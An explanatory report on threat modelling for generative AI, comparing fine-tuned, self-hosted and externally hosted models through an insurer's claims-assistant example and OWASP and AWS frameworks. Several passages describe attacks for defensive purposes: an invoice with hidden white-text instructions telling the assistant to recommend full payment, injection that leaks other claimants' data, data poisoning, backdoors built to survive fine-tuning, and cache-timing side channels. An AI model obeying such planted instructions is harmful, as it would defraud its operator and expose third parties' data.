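# Threat models for generative AI that an organisation trains or fine-tunes itself, compared with externally hosted models

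## What is a threat model, and how can an organisation obtain a generative model?

A generative model is a program trained on a very large number of examples to produce text, images or other material. Large language models, which work with text, can answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. An organisation can obtain a generative model by renting access to one that another company runs, downloading one to run on its own machines, training an existing model further on its own data, or building one from scratch. This choice determines who holds the data, who can alter the model and who can repair it after an attack.

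The company that trained a model which others use is that model's *provider*, and often it runs the model for them as well. An organisation that trains or fine-tunes the model it uses is a *builder*. (The European Union's AI Act gives "provider" a legal meaning of its own, which does not always match this one.)

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out, preferably before an attack, how someone could harm a system and what its owner should do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, divides the work into four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong, what to do about that, and whether the job was good enough. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) starts from the data instead, and treats threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attacks on selected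 data and the defence of that data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still listed the guide as a draft in January 2025, but its focus on data suits generative models because much of what an attacker wants from them is data.

An insurer, for example, might want an assistant for its claims staff that reads each new claim, picks out the points that matter and drafts a reply. The insurer in this example has 20,000 old claim files of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10 million tokens in total. The files contain names, injuries, repair bills and the insurer's reasons for paying or refusing. Such a project would not be unusual. The EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly still as a proof of concept. Most reported uses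 were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports.

The insurer first lists its assets: the claim files, the questions staff type in, the model and its answers. Then it lists what an attacker could access. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers of generative models by what they control. Some can alter part of the training data, some can only send the model questions, some can plant text in documents the model reads while it works, and some can change the model's parameters directly.

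For each asset an attacker could reach, the insurer writes down the harm that could result. The *AI Security Overview* from the security organisation OWASP groups attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting. In a claims department, that could mean a stranger reading someone's medical history, a claimant getting money he is not due, or an assistant that stops working on the morning after a storm. The insurer then matches each harm with controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack.

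Much of a threat model's value comes from ruling out threats that don't matter to the organisation. OWASP reports many cases of organisations protecting themselves against threats that made no difference to them, and it gives two examples of threats that can be ruled out. A builder need not defend against the reconstruction of its training data if those data are not sensitive. In the other example, an assistant reads untrusted documents, but its owner worries only about leaks of company data and the system has no way to send anything to an outsider. An attacker who takes control of the assistant therefore cannot cause the leak that the owner fears.

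The insurer can mitigate each risk that remains after this sorting by adding controls, transfer it to an outside party through insurance or outsourcing, avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. Outsourcing transfers much of the work of securing the model to the company that hosts it, but OWASP states clearly that the customer stays accountable. Where the customer cannot apply a control itself, it has to require the control from the supplier and check the evidence that it is in place.

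### Weights, training and retrieval

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable hardware can run the model without anyone's permission. An *open-weight* model is one whose provider publishes the weights for others to download, run and modify.

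*Pre-training* is the first and largest stage of training. Software feeds the model text from books, web pages and code, has it predict the next token, and shifts the weights slightly so that the correct token becomes more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token is the answer. Repeating these steps over trillions of tokens gives the model its grammar, general knowledge and ability to handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

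*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, called the *base model*, on a smaller, selected dataset. The insurer might fine-tune a model on old claims, each paired with the letter an experienced handler wrote in reply, so that the model learns the house style and the usual grounds for a decision. Providers also fine-tune models before release to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

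Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that the builder trains while the base model stays fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the builder trains two narrow tables of weights whose product has the same shape as a large table in the base model, and the model adds that product to the large table. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. Two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, hold about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent of that number. The adapter is therefore a small separate file, useless without its base model, and the builder can swap or delete it without changing the base model.

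*Retrieval* leaves the model's weights unchanged. The insurer's software splits the claim files into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a handler asks a question, the software finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 38% of surveyed insurers use retrieval, 21% fine-tune and 27% do neither.

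The two methods differ in security because of where the files end up. A retrieval system can check whether the person asking has permission to see a passage before passing it on, but a model's weights allow no such check. AWS's *Securing generative AI*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, explains that a user has access to either the whole model or none of it, and that access to the model means potential access to everything in its training data. AWS therefore advises builders to classify a tuned model at the level of the most sensitive data that went into it. Retrieval has an advantage only if someone builds the permission check, and OWASP warns that the index rarely enforces the same document-by-document permissions as the system the files came from.

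All these set-ups are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in the model's input to make it act against its operator's wishes. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. Training a model in-house does not remove this weakness. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, while in an indirect one, the attacker leaves them in material the model will read. For example, a claimant could add a line in white type to a repair invoice, telling the assistant to recommend full payment. The handler would not see the line, but the model would read it with the rest of the invoice.

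### Five arrangements

AWS and OWASP divide the options differently. AWS has five "scopes", from a public chatbot to a self-trained model, but no separate scope for an open-weight model that an organisation runs itself. OWASP has three delivery models, in which an organisation uses a hosted model, runs an external one, or trains or adapts one. The table below combines the two divisions in roughly increasing order of ownership, with the insurer as customer or builder.

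| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who holds the weights | Who holds the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, used as it is | The insurer keeps its files, but the host receives every question and every passage sent with it | The provider or hosting company | The provider or hosting company |
| Ready-made open-weight model, run in-house | The insurer | The insurer has a copy | The insurer |
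| Fine-tuning on a provider's platform | The insurer has the originals and the platform gets a copy for training | Normally the provider, the tuned version included | The provider |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model on owned or rented machines | The insurer, with a copy on the cloud company's machines if it rents | The insurer, both base model and tuned version | The insurer or a cloud company |
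| Pre-training from nothing | The insurer, including the whole pre-training collection | The insurer | The insurer or a cloud company |

An externally hosted model can be open-weight or closed. Some companies run open-weight models for paying customers, who don't need their own machines and can later move the same model elsewhere. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider for the weights as well as the service. In both cases, the host's machines must have the input in readable form for the model to process it.

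An insurer that runs a ready-made open-weight model in-house keeps the claim files on its own systems, but becomes responsible for choosing the model, checking that the download is genuine, isolating the model and patching the software around it. It learns little about how the model was made, because the pre-training data and training process stay with the provider and the weights do not reveal what went into them.

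Fine-tuning on a provider's platform fits the ranking worst. The insurer uploads its files, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the insurer then uses the tuned model over a network. The insurer holds neither the weights nor the machines, so it has less than an organisation that runs a downloaded model, but it has shaped the model's behaviour and must answer for the examples it chose. OWASP's decision tree explains this mismatch because it separates the question of who trains the model from that of who runs it, and the answers can differ. OWASP also draws separate threat diagrams for ready-made models according to who hosts them. It describes responsibility for fine-tuning a hosted model as shared. The insurer and the provider have to settle the details in their contract, including whether the insurer can take the tuned weights away and how long the platform keeps the training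 files.

An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines controls the data, the training process and the resulting model. If it rents the machines, the cloud company has physical possession of them. The insurer might also hire an outside firm to do the training. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts such a firm among the possible attackers, because it receives the client's data and could tamper with the model before handing it over.

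AWS describes an organisation that trains a model from scratch as owning "every aspect of the model". The organisation is responsible for the whole model, but its knowledge of the model is much less complete. A pre-training collection comes largely from the public internet, where strangers wrote the text and can still change it, and Wang and colleagues consider such collections too large for any developer to audit in full. If the insurer trained from scratch, it would not have to worry about a provider's base model, but it would depend on text from a very large number of unknown authors.

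### Several arrangements in one product

The insurer's assistant will probably span several rows of the table. To handle one claim, a small in-house open-weight model could strip out names and policy numbers, a search model fine-tuned on old claims could find similar cases, and a hosted model could then write the reply. Labelling the whole product "hosted" or "in-house" would obscure either the fine-tuning data or the text sent to the hosted model.

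OWASP therefore recommends recording who is responsible for each component. The insurer maps how data, instructions and actions move through the system, lists the models, datasets, prompts, indexes and tools involved, and names an owner or supplier for each. The search model needs separate entries for the base model, the 20,000 files, the training software and the tuned weights, because a different party may be responsible for each. The insurer also needs to keep the record up to date, and OWASP advises retesting whenever the model version or document sources change, because such changes can invalidate earlier test results.

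### How much computation training takes

Pre-training and fine-tuning use the same mechanism at vastly different scales. The usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight contributed to the error, so that the weight can be adjusted, takes about four more. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) also describes an approach based on a model's architecture, and another based on the hardware.

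For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text:

6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP

For one pass of the same model over the insurer's 10 million tokens:

6 × (8×10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8×10^17 FLOP

In the example, pre-training takes 1.5 million times as much compute as the pass over the claim files. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on large datasets. The pre-training run uses about seven times that amount, and the pass over the claim files uses roughly 1/200,000 of that amount.

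The fine-tuning figure is a minimum for a project that updates all the model's weights. Builders often go over the data several times, and three passes would take 1.44×10^18 FLOP. The rule also excludes the compute used for failed attempts and tests, and it doesn't cover prices or staffing. Training an adapter takes less compute because the fixed weights need no corrections, which lowers the factor from 6 to about 4.

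None of this changes the order of magnitude much. A single processor that sustained 2×10^14 operations a second would finish one pass over the claim files in 40 minutes, and the pre-training run would take it about 114 years. An organisation would notice someone pre-training a model of that size, but an employee with access to the claim files and one such processor could fine-tune one in about an hour, leaving the insurer's list of components out of date.

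## How does the threat diagram change when an organisation trains or fine-tunes a model?

Fine-tuning a model adds seven threats to an organisation's list and removes none. Running a model in-house adds no threats, but it gives the organisation more work on five threats that a host would otherwise handle wholly or in part. These counts come from applying OWASP's list of threats to the five arrangements, and they depend on how finely OWASP divides that list.

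### Three places of attack and six kinds of impact

The threat diagrams in OWASP's AI Exchange, a public and continually updated collection of threats and controls, put attacks in three places. During development, an attacker can reach the data, the training process or the model. Once the model is in use, an attacker may need only to supply input and perhaps read the answers, as in prompt injection. The third place is the running system, where an attacker breaks into the machines or connections, for example to copy questions on their way to the model.

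OWASP lists six kinds of impact. Three are leaks: of training and test data, of the model itself, and of input, which includes the documents and standing instructions that the software adds to a user's question. The other three are manipulated behaviour, a model that stops working or becomes too unreliable to use, and damage to ordinary assets such as a customer database.

Attacks on different parts of the system can have the same impact. Someone who wants the insurer's training data could break into the database that holds the claim files, or could query the trained model and work out from its answers whether a certain person's file was in the training data. A single attack can also involve more than one part of the system. In one of OWASP's examples, an intruder steals a model from the development environment, experiments on the copy to find an input that works, and then sends that input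 to the deployed system.

OWASP's August 2025 edition had one diagram for generative AI that an organisation trains or fine-tunes and another for generative AI that it uses "as-is". By October 2026 the web version had a general map and two maps for ready-made models, one for self-hosting and one for external hosting. The newer maps are better for an organisation that runs a downloaded model, because the older edition covered hosting mainly through a few questions to ask the supplier. They are less convenient for an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model, because it now has to start from the general map, which also covers other kinds of AI.

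These diagrams are images, so the table below is a reconstruction from OWASP's text, its 18-row matrix of threats and its decision tree. OWASP does not divide the matrix into five arrangements, so the entries are inferences, and a particular contract or product could change some of them.

### The matrix across five arrangements

"Own" means the organisation has to control the threat. "Supplier" means the supplier controls it and the organisation has to check that it does. "Both" means each controls a part. "Absent" means the organisation has no training process, data or model of its own for the attack to reach. The two right-hand columns assume that the builder owns its machines. If it rents them, the cloud company shares the work of protecting them.

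| Threat | Hosted, used as it is | Open-weight, run in-house | Fine-tuned on a platform | Fine-tuned in-house | Pre-trained from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Both | Both | Both | Both | Own |
| Indirect prompt injection | Both | Both | Both | Both | Own |
| Evasion: input data that misleads a classifier | Both | Both | Both | Both | Own |
| Tampering with the running model | Supplier | Own | Supplier | Own | Own |
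| Tampering with the model during development | Absent | Absent | Supplier | Own | Own |
| Poisoning of training or fine-tuning data | Absent | Absent | Both | Own | Own |
| A tampered model from a supplier | Supplier | Both | Supplier | Both | Absent |
| Training data appearing in answers | Supplier | Supplier | Both | Both | Own |
| Reconstruction of training data, or membership inference | Absent | Absent | Both | Own | Own |
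| Leak of training data from the development environment | Absent | Absent | Both | Own | Own |
| Copying the model by collecting its answers | Absent | Absent | Both | Own | Own |
| Theft of the running model | Absent | Absent | Supplier | Own | Own |
| Theft of the model during development | Absent | Absent | Supplier | Own | Own |
| Exhaustion of computing resources | Both | Own | Both | Own | Own |
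| Leak of input | Both | Own | Both | Own | Own |
| Output that carries an attack on other software | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Ordinary attacks on the running system | Both | Own | Both | Own | Own |
| Ordinary attacks on development and suppliers | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Moving from a hosted model to a downloaded one changes five rows. The insurer now has to protect the weights on its own server, keep questions and answers from leaking, patch the surrounding software, cope with a flood of requests (which could instead produce a large bill with a hosted model), and check the download for tampering. AWS also recommends scanning the files for vulnerabilities. When another company hosts the model, AWS expects that company to make these checks.

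Fine-tuning changes eight rows, whether the insurer tunes on a platform or in-house. Seven go from absent to present because the insurer now has its own training set, training process and model. Someone could poison the claim files, copy them from the training server or steal the tuned weights. The eighth row, training data appearing in the model's answers, already applies to a ready-made model, which could reveal confidential or copyrighted text the provider used. A tuned model could also reveal the insurer's claim files.

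Two of the threats marked "absent" can still affect an insurer that trains nothing. A provider's training data may be poisoned, but the damage would reach the insurer inside a finished model, so it is listed in the table as a tampered model from a supplier. OWASP asks about model theft only if the organisation trains or fine-tunes, since a customer loses no property of its own when someone steals a provider's weights. The customer may still be harmed, because an attacker with a copy of the model, or a similar one, can prepare attacks on it without anyone noticing. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can download it instead of stealing it.

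When the insurer fine-tunes a model on a platform, the two share responsibility for 12 of the 18 threats, more than in any other column. To prevent poisoning, for instance, the insurer has to choose sound training examples and the platform has to protect its copy of them. AWS describes a similar split in Amazon Bedrock, its service for using hosted models. AWS keeps the tuned weights in storage it controls, but the customer can encrypt them with a key the customer manages. Anyone using the model then also needs permission to use the key.

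Pre-training removes the threat of a tampered base model, because there is no base model, but it makes the builder responsible for all the pre-training data. The builder also still depends on other people's software, which is why the last row reads "Both" even in the final column.

### Why prompt injection stays in every column

Training gives an organisation some influence over how a model responds to planted instructions, but the finished model still has to read the claimant's invoice, which may contain them. In its August 2025 edition, OWASP described preventing prompt injection as mostly the model supplier's work. An organisation that trains a model from scratch takes over that work, while one that fine-tunes a model shares it with the supplier, because fine-tuning may strengthen or weaken the supplier's protections.

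Neither can rely on it. AWS advises organisations to assume that an injection can succeed and that the user can see the entire prompt and make the model produce any output. A web application firewall does not help much either, because it looks for code in places where code doesn't belong, and an injected instruction is ordinary language.

Dependable controls limit what a manipulated model can do. In AWS's example, a shop's chatbot fetches a customer's last ten orders. A customer might tell the chatbot to pretend he is someone else. If the software sends the customer's real identity with every request, and the order system checks it, he can't get anyone else's orders even if he fools the model. The shop needs this check whether it uses a hosted model or one it trained itself.

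OWASP names three conditions for a leak through injection: an attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and something can carry those data to the attacker. The insurer's claims assistant could meet all three, because it reads documents from claimants, looks up other people's claims and drafts a reply to the claimant. An instruction hidden in a document could lead the assistant to include details from a similar case in the letter, and a hurried handler might send it. The insurer could limit the lookup to passages that the claimant is entitled to see, or remove names from the passages before the model reads them. Either measure protects the assistant regardless of who trained the model.

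Evasion also stays in every column. The attacker misleads the model with data instead of instructions, as when a spammer adds words that make a filter miss the message. Evasion matters to the insurer only if the assistant sorts or judges claims, for example by flagging suspected fraud.

### Controls that need access to training

OWASP lists 13 development-time controls that belong to data and model engineers. A customer can apply a few of them from outside, such as repeated testing and tests for unwanted bias, since these need only the ability to question the model. Most of the others require access to the training data or the training process, as do several controls that OWASP lists elsewhere:

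- Data quality checks look for errors and planted examples before training begins.
- Separate training environments keep sensitive files and model weights away from ordinary development systems, so that fewer people can read or change them.
- Adversarial training adds examples of attacks, paired with the right response, to the training set.
- Additional or deliberately altered training data can weaken the influence of a planted example.
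- Removing or disguising names and other personal details reduces what the model could later reveal.
- Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their files.

These controls cover only the builder's own part of the training. The insurer can check its 20,000 claim files and restrict access to the server that holds them, but it cannot check the provider's pre-training data in the same way. If it has the weights, it can try to repair a poisoned model after training, which OWASP mentions as an option for organisations with the necessary expertise. A customer that reaches a closed model over a network cannot do this and must ask the provider for evidence instead.

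OWASP also warns that many of the controls are expensive and that changing the learning process or the data can affect the model in unintended ways. For example, masking every injury in the claim files would protect claimants but also remove much of what the insurer wants the model to learn.

According to AWS's table of controls, a customer becomes responsible for cleaning the training data when it fine-tunes a model, and for hardening the model against attack only when it trains one from scratch. Responsibility for content filters also changes. A provider normally builds filters into its model and service, and customers usually cannot adjust them. AWS gives the example of a health application that needs anatomical words the provider's filter blocks, and suggests fine-tuning or fully training a model in that case. An insurer that handles injury claims could have the same problem. If it trained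 its own model to solve it, it would also have to decide what to filter and do the filtering itself.

### The insurer's two threat lists

OWASP's decision tree is a series of questions about a system, and the answers determine which threats to list. Applying it to two versions of the claims assistant shows how the choice of model changes that list more clearly than the full matrix does. Both versions have standing instructions, look up similar claims in an index and draft letters that a handler reads before sending. The first uses an unmodified hosted model, and the second uses an open-weight model that the insurer fine-tuned on its claim files and runs on its own machines.

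| OWASP's question, shortened | Hosted model | Fine-tuned open-weight model, in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Direct and indirect prompt injection | The same two |
| Who trains it? | A tampered model from the provider | A tampered base model; poisoned fine-tuning data; tampering with the model during fine-tuning |
| Does the system add data to the input? | Manipulation of the index or standing instructions; a leak of either | The same two |
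| Who runs it? | Tampering with the running model, which the host has to prevent | The same threat, which the insurer has to prevent |
| Could training data or added data leak? | Retrieved passages in answers | Retrieved or memorised passages in answers; theft of the training files; reconstruction of training data; membership inference |
| Could someone steal the organisation's model? | Nothing to add | Copying through answers; theft during development; theft of the running model; a leak of training code or settings |
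| Is the input sensitive? | A leak from the insurer or the host | A leak from the insurer |
| Does the model write text? | Output that carries an attack on other software | The same |
| Threats to consider in every case | Exhaustion of computing resources | The same |

The hosted version has 10 threats and the fine-tuned version has 19. No threat disappears, although responsibility for some moves to a different party. The list is longer than the matrix because the tree also covers the index, the standing instructions and the training code. If the insurer dropped the index after fine-tuning, it would remove the threats to the index but not those to the standing instructions, and it could no longer check permissions passage by passage.

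Some of the nine additions matter more than others. Membership inference matters only if a record's presence in the training data reveals something sensitive. It might here, because it would tell an outsider that a person had made a claim. However, OWASP rates membership inference and reconstruction as typically low or zero risks for generative models. The insurer should probably list both threats but work first on protecting the training files, which a thief could read without any special technique.

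An organisation that fine-tunes a model has to follow two branches of OWASP's current tree, because the provider trained the base model and the organisation trained the rest. When the tree asks who trains the model, the answer "the supplier" leads to a tampered model, and the answer "you" leads to poisoned data and tampering during development. An insurer that fine-tunes a model but gives only the second answer would leave the base model off its list. OWASP was clearer on this point in its August 2025 edition, where it told organisations that train models to prevent "a poisoned pre-trained model in case you finetune".

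Someone could have put a backdoor in the base model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The insurer's fine-tuning might not remove it, and Wang and colleagues describe an attack that a research team designed to survive fine-tuning. The claim files in the insurer's training set could also introduce a backdoor, because outsiders such as claimants, garages and doctors wrote much of what is in them. Fine-tuning therefore adds a second way to end up with a backdoor, beyond the one that customers of ready-made models already face.

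### Other ways to divide the problem

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. Scope 1 is a consumer chatbot, and scope 2 is a business application with generative AI built in. In scope 3, the organisation builds its own application on somebody else's model. In scope 4 it fine-tunes that model, and in scope 5 it trains one from scratch.

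AWS's diagrams for the scopes all follow a prompt from the user through the application to the model and back, with colours showing who controls each part. Scopes 1 and 2 share a diagram because the difference between them is contractual, and in both the customer controls only its own data. The customer also controls the application in scope 3, the fine-tuning data and tuned model in scope 4, and every part in scope 5.

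AWS's single scale of ownership is easier to use than OWASP's matrix, because a manager can place a project in a scope within minutes and see roughly which new work it brings. But it cannot show separately who trains the model and who runs it. Within scope 3, AWS distinguishes downloaded models from hosted ones only by marking certain controls as applying to self-hosted models. An organisation that looked only at the scope number could miss the five rows that change when it hosts the model itself.

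Academic reviews tend to start from the attacker or the system's design. Wang and colleagues divide a model's life into five scenarios and name the possible attackers in each. They treat outsourced fine-tuning separately from in-house fine-tuning because the attacker's power differs. A dishonest training firm controls the entire process, while someone who slips poisoned examples into an organisation's own training set controls only a fraction of the data. The insurer's table entry for poisoned data would be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need different defences. If it outsources the work, it can test the returned model against the clean files it handed over, but if it tunes the model in-house, it may not know which of its files are clean.

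*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that drew on 198 papers about attacks and defences, presents a more detailed scheme. It builds scenarios by combining six use cases with seven design choices, including the source of the data, where the model runs, where the prompts come from and whether the system keeps learning from its users. Three use cases belong to development (pre-training, fine-tuning and preparing a retrieval system) and three to operation (a chatbot, an application with a model inside it, and an agent that can take actions).

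Four of the six development threats in their list affect pre-training, and five affect fine-tuning. The additional one is the poisoning of fine-tuning data. This supports the conclusion from the insurer's lists that fine-tuning is not simply a smaller and safer version of pre-training. But the count does not measure how often these attacks happen, and it would change if the threats were divided differently.

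Moia and colleagues also consider how people reach the model, which neither AWS's scopes nor the five arrangements capture. They list membership inference, extraction of memorised data and replication of the model as threats only to chatbots, where the user decides exactly what the model receives. In an application with a model inside it, software writes the prompt. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on sensitive files could therefore reduce these threats by giving staff a form with fixed functions instead of an open chat box. The form may not protect the model completely, because claimants' documents still supply part of the prompt.

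Continuous learning has the opposite effect. If the insurer retrained its model on handlers' corrections every month, each handler would contribute to the training data, and a careless or dishonest one could influence later versions. Moia and colleagues list the poisoning of such feedback as a separate threat. Monthly retraining would not move the insurer to a different one of the five arrangements, because the insurer was already a builder.

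### Likelihood and competence

Every row of the threat table looks equally important, and none of the diagrams shows how likely an attack is. OWASP leaves estimating likelihood to a later step of its risk analysis, for which it lists factors including the attacker's access, motive, skill and budget, the number of possible attackers, the risk of getting caught and the record of past incidents.

Because of these factors, several of the nine threats that fine-tuning adds may matter less than indirect prompt injection, which both versions of the system face. OWASP gives the example of a system that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Patients normally have no reason to deceive it, but a patient who wants compensation from a restaurant might fake a rash. The insurer's claimants have that kind of motive, and they already send in documents that the assistant reads, so indirect prompt injection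 should rank high in both versions. Copying the tuned model through its answers should rank much lower, because only the insurer's staff can query it and few outsiders would gain much from a model that writes claims letters.

The diagrams also don't show how well an organisation can do the work assigned to it. The table uses the same "Own" label for a bank with a large security department and an insurer whose only machine-learning engineer is about to leave. OWASP acknowledges in its discussion of hosting that a vendor may protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own. In that case, moving the claims assistant in-house would change the entry for input leaks from "Both" to "Own" and make a leak more likely.

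A "Supplier" entry can be just as uncertain. OWASP finds that providers are typically not very open about their security measures, so the insurer may be unable to make the checks the entry calls for. If the provider will not explain how it handles a threat, OWASP says the customer must accept the risk, add its own protection or find another supplier. Adding protection against a tampered model may require the weights and people who know how to examine them. An insurer that chose a hosted model because it had no such people would then have to accept the risk or find another supplier.

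## Which threats come with a model that another company hosts?

A customer of a hosted model sends its text to the provider, where it may be stored longer than the customer expected or from which it may reach companies the customer never dealt with. The provider may also change the model, retire it or cut off access, and the customer usually has no copy to use instead.

### One request to a hosted model

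Suppose a claims handler asks the insurer's AI assistant to draft a reply to a woman who hurt her back in a car accident. The insurer's software adds its standing instructions, her letter, her medical report and passages from three similar claims, then sends everything to the host. The host now has her details and those of three people who have nothing to do with her accident. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* warns that retrieval can add other people's data to a prompt in this way, and that metadata can link a sensitive prompt to a named user.

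Encryption protects the request as it crosses the internet, but the host has to decrypt it. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for customers who connect their own software to its models, the company uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses inside the chosen region. A subcontractor's systems may therefore handle readable text before the model does. The model's answer may repeat the medical details, and the host encrypts it before sending it back.

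The host may store several copies along the way. OpenAI's rules differ for each, and they change if OpenAI approves the customer for a setting called zero data retention:

| Copy | By default | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it | The logs leave out the customer's content |
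| Answers stored by OpenAI's Responses interface | At least 30 days | No copy |
| Cached calculations from the prompt, in encrypted form | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Saved conversations, uploaded files and hosted search indexes | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Images that a filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

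The fourth row probably matters most to the insurer. If the insurer uses OpenAI's hosted index instead of its own, OpenAI holds all 20,000 files, even with zero data retention. Sending the files as embeddings (the lists of numbers that many search indexes use to represent text) would not hide their contents. OWASP cites research that recovered 50–70% of the words from embedded sentences, and up to 92% of short texts exactly.

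OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. Under one replacement, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. Under another, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that an automated filter has flagged. An insurer's files on assaults and poisonings could plausibly trigger such a filter.

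The provider's logs are a likelier source of a leak than training on customers' data, though customers often worry more about training. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface (API) since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. OWASP finds that the vast majority of providers do not train on customers' input, and argues that secret training would come to light because outsiders have ways to detect it. The insurer should still check what its contract says about training.

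Other customers of the same host may learn something too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, several of which concern the cache in the table above. A host stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. An attacker can therefore test guesses about another customer's prompt by timing the responses. The review describes an audit from the second half of 2024 in which researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared the cache between customers. Providers may have separated their caches since the audit. The insurer's standing instructions are an easier target than the claimant's letter, because an attacker would have to guess the instructions before reaching the letter.

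Someone watching the network can learn about a model's answers without breaking the encryption. Many services send an answer one token at a time, and the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the token. Zhou and colleagues report that one team reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses from packet sizes and inferred the topic of 55%. The insurer can avoid much of this risk by having its software wait for the complete letter, since the handler doesn't need to watch it appear word by word.

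### What a "private instance" may mean

A "private instance" that a provider sells to the insurer may be any of several arrangements. OWASP warns that sometimes only the API is private, and the model runs on machines that the vendor shares among customers. The provider might instead reserve machines for one customer but still operate them. Zhou and colleagues use "private deployment" for a stronger arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

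To find out which one it is buying, the insurer can ask whose processes run the model, who can log in to the machines, who holds the logs and whether other customers share the cache. If the model runs in the vendor's processes, the claim files leave the insurer's environment in readable form, whatever the product is called.

A provider that stores data in the customer's chosen region may still process it elsewhere. OpenAI offers to store customers' content in ten regions, but in November 2026 it offered to run the models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British insurer could therefore store its data in the United Kingdom and still have OpenAI process each claim abroad. Billing records and other account data may leave the chosen region even if the content stays there.

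Some technologies can hide text from the host. Certain processors run a model inside a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot inspect, and Zhou and colleagues reported a slowdown below 7% for most requests on one such chip. The customer cannot turn this protection on, and can verify it only if the provider allows it. Cryptographic methods let a model compute on text that nobody running it can read, but they are far too slow for claims letters. One system took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 300-token letter would take about 25 hours.

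### When a court or a subcontractor gets in the way

A provider may promise in good faith to delete data after 30 days, but a court can order it to keep the data. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not users of ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. An insurer on an ordinary API contract would therefore have been affected, whatever that contract said about deletion.

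The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to a list of news websites, wherever the accounts were located. OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

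Conversations stored for a lawsuit can later be disclosed. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that it complied with a later order to provide 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing or masking personal details and restricting what the newspaper could copy. OpenAI is a party to the case, so its account is hardly neutral, but it had to comply with both orders despite objecting to them. It also notes that Anthropic, another AI company, was willing to produce five million conversations in separate litigation. The programmer Simon Willison thought the preservation order might push paying API customers towards other providers. Switching would have avoided this order, but any provider that stores prompts can receive a similar one.

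A provider's suppliers can also leak data. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website where customers manage their API accounts. OpenAI disclosed the breach later that month and stopped using Mixpanel. The dataset held names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or access keys. Such a leak would not have exposed the insurer's claims, but an attacker could have used it to identify the employees who ran the account and send them convincing fake emails from OpenAI.

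### Losing control of the model

Some model names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version, while others refer to a fixed version, usually with a date in the name. If an insurer uses an alias, its assistant's assessments of whiplash claims could become more generous without any change to the insurer's own software. Such a change is a threat to integrity even when the provider means to improve the model.

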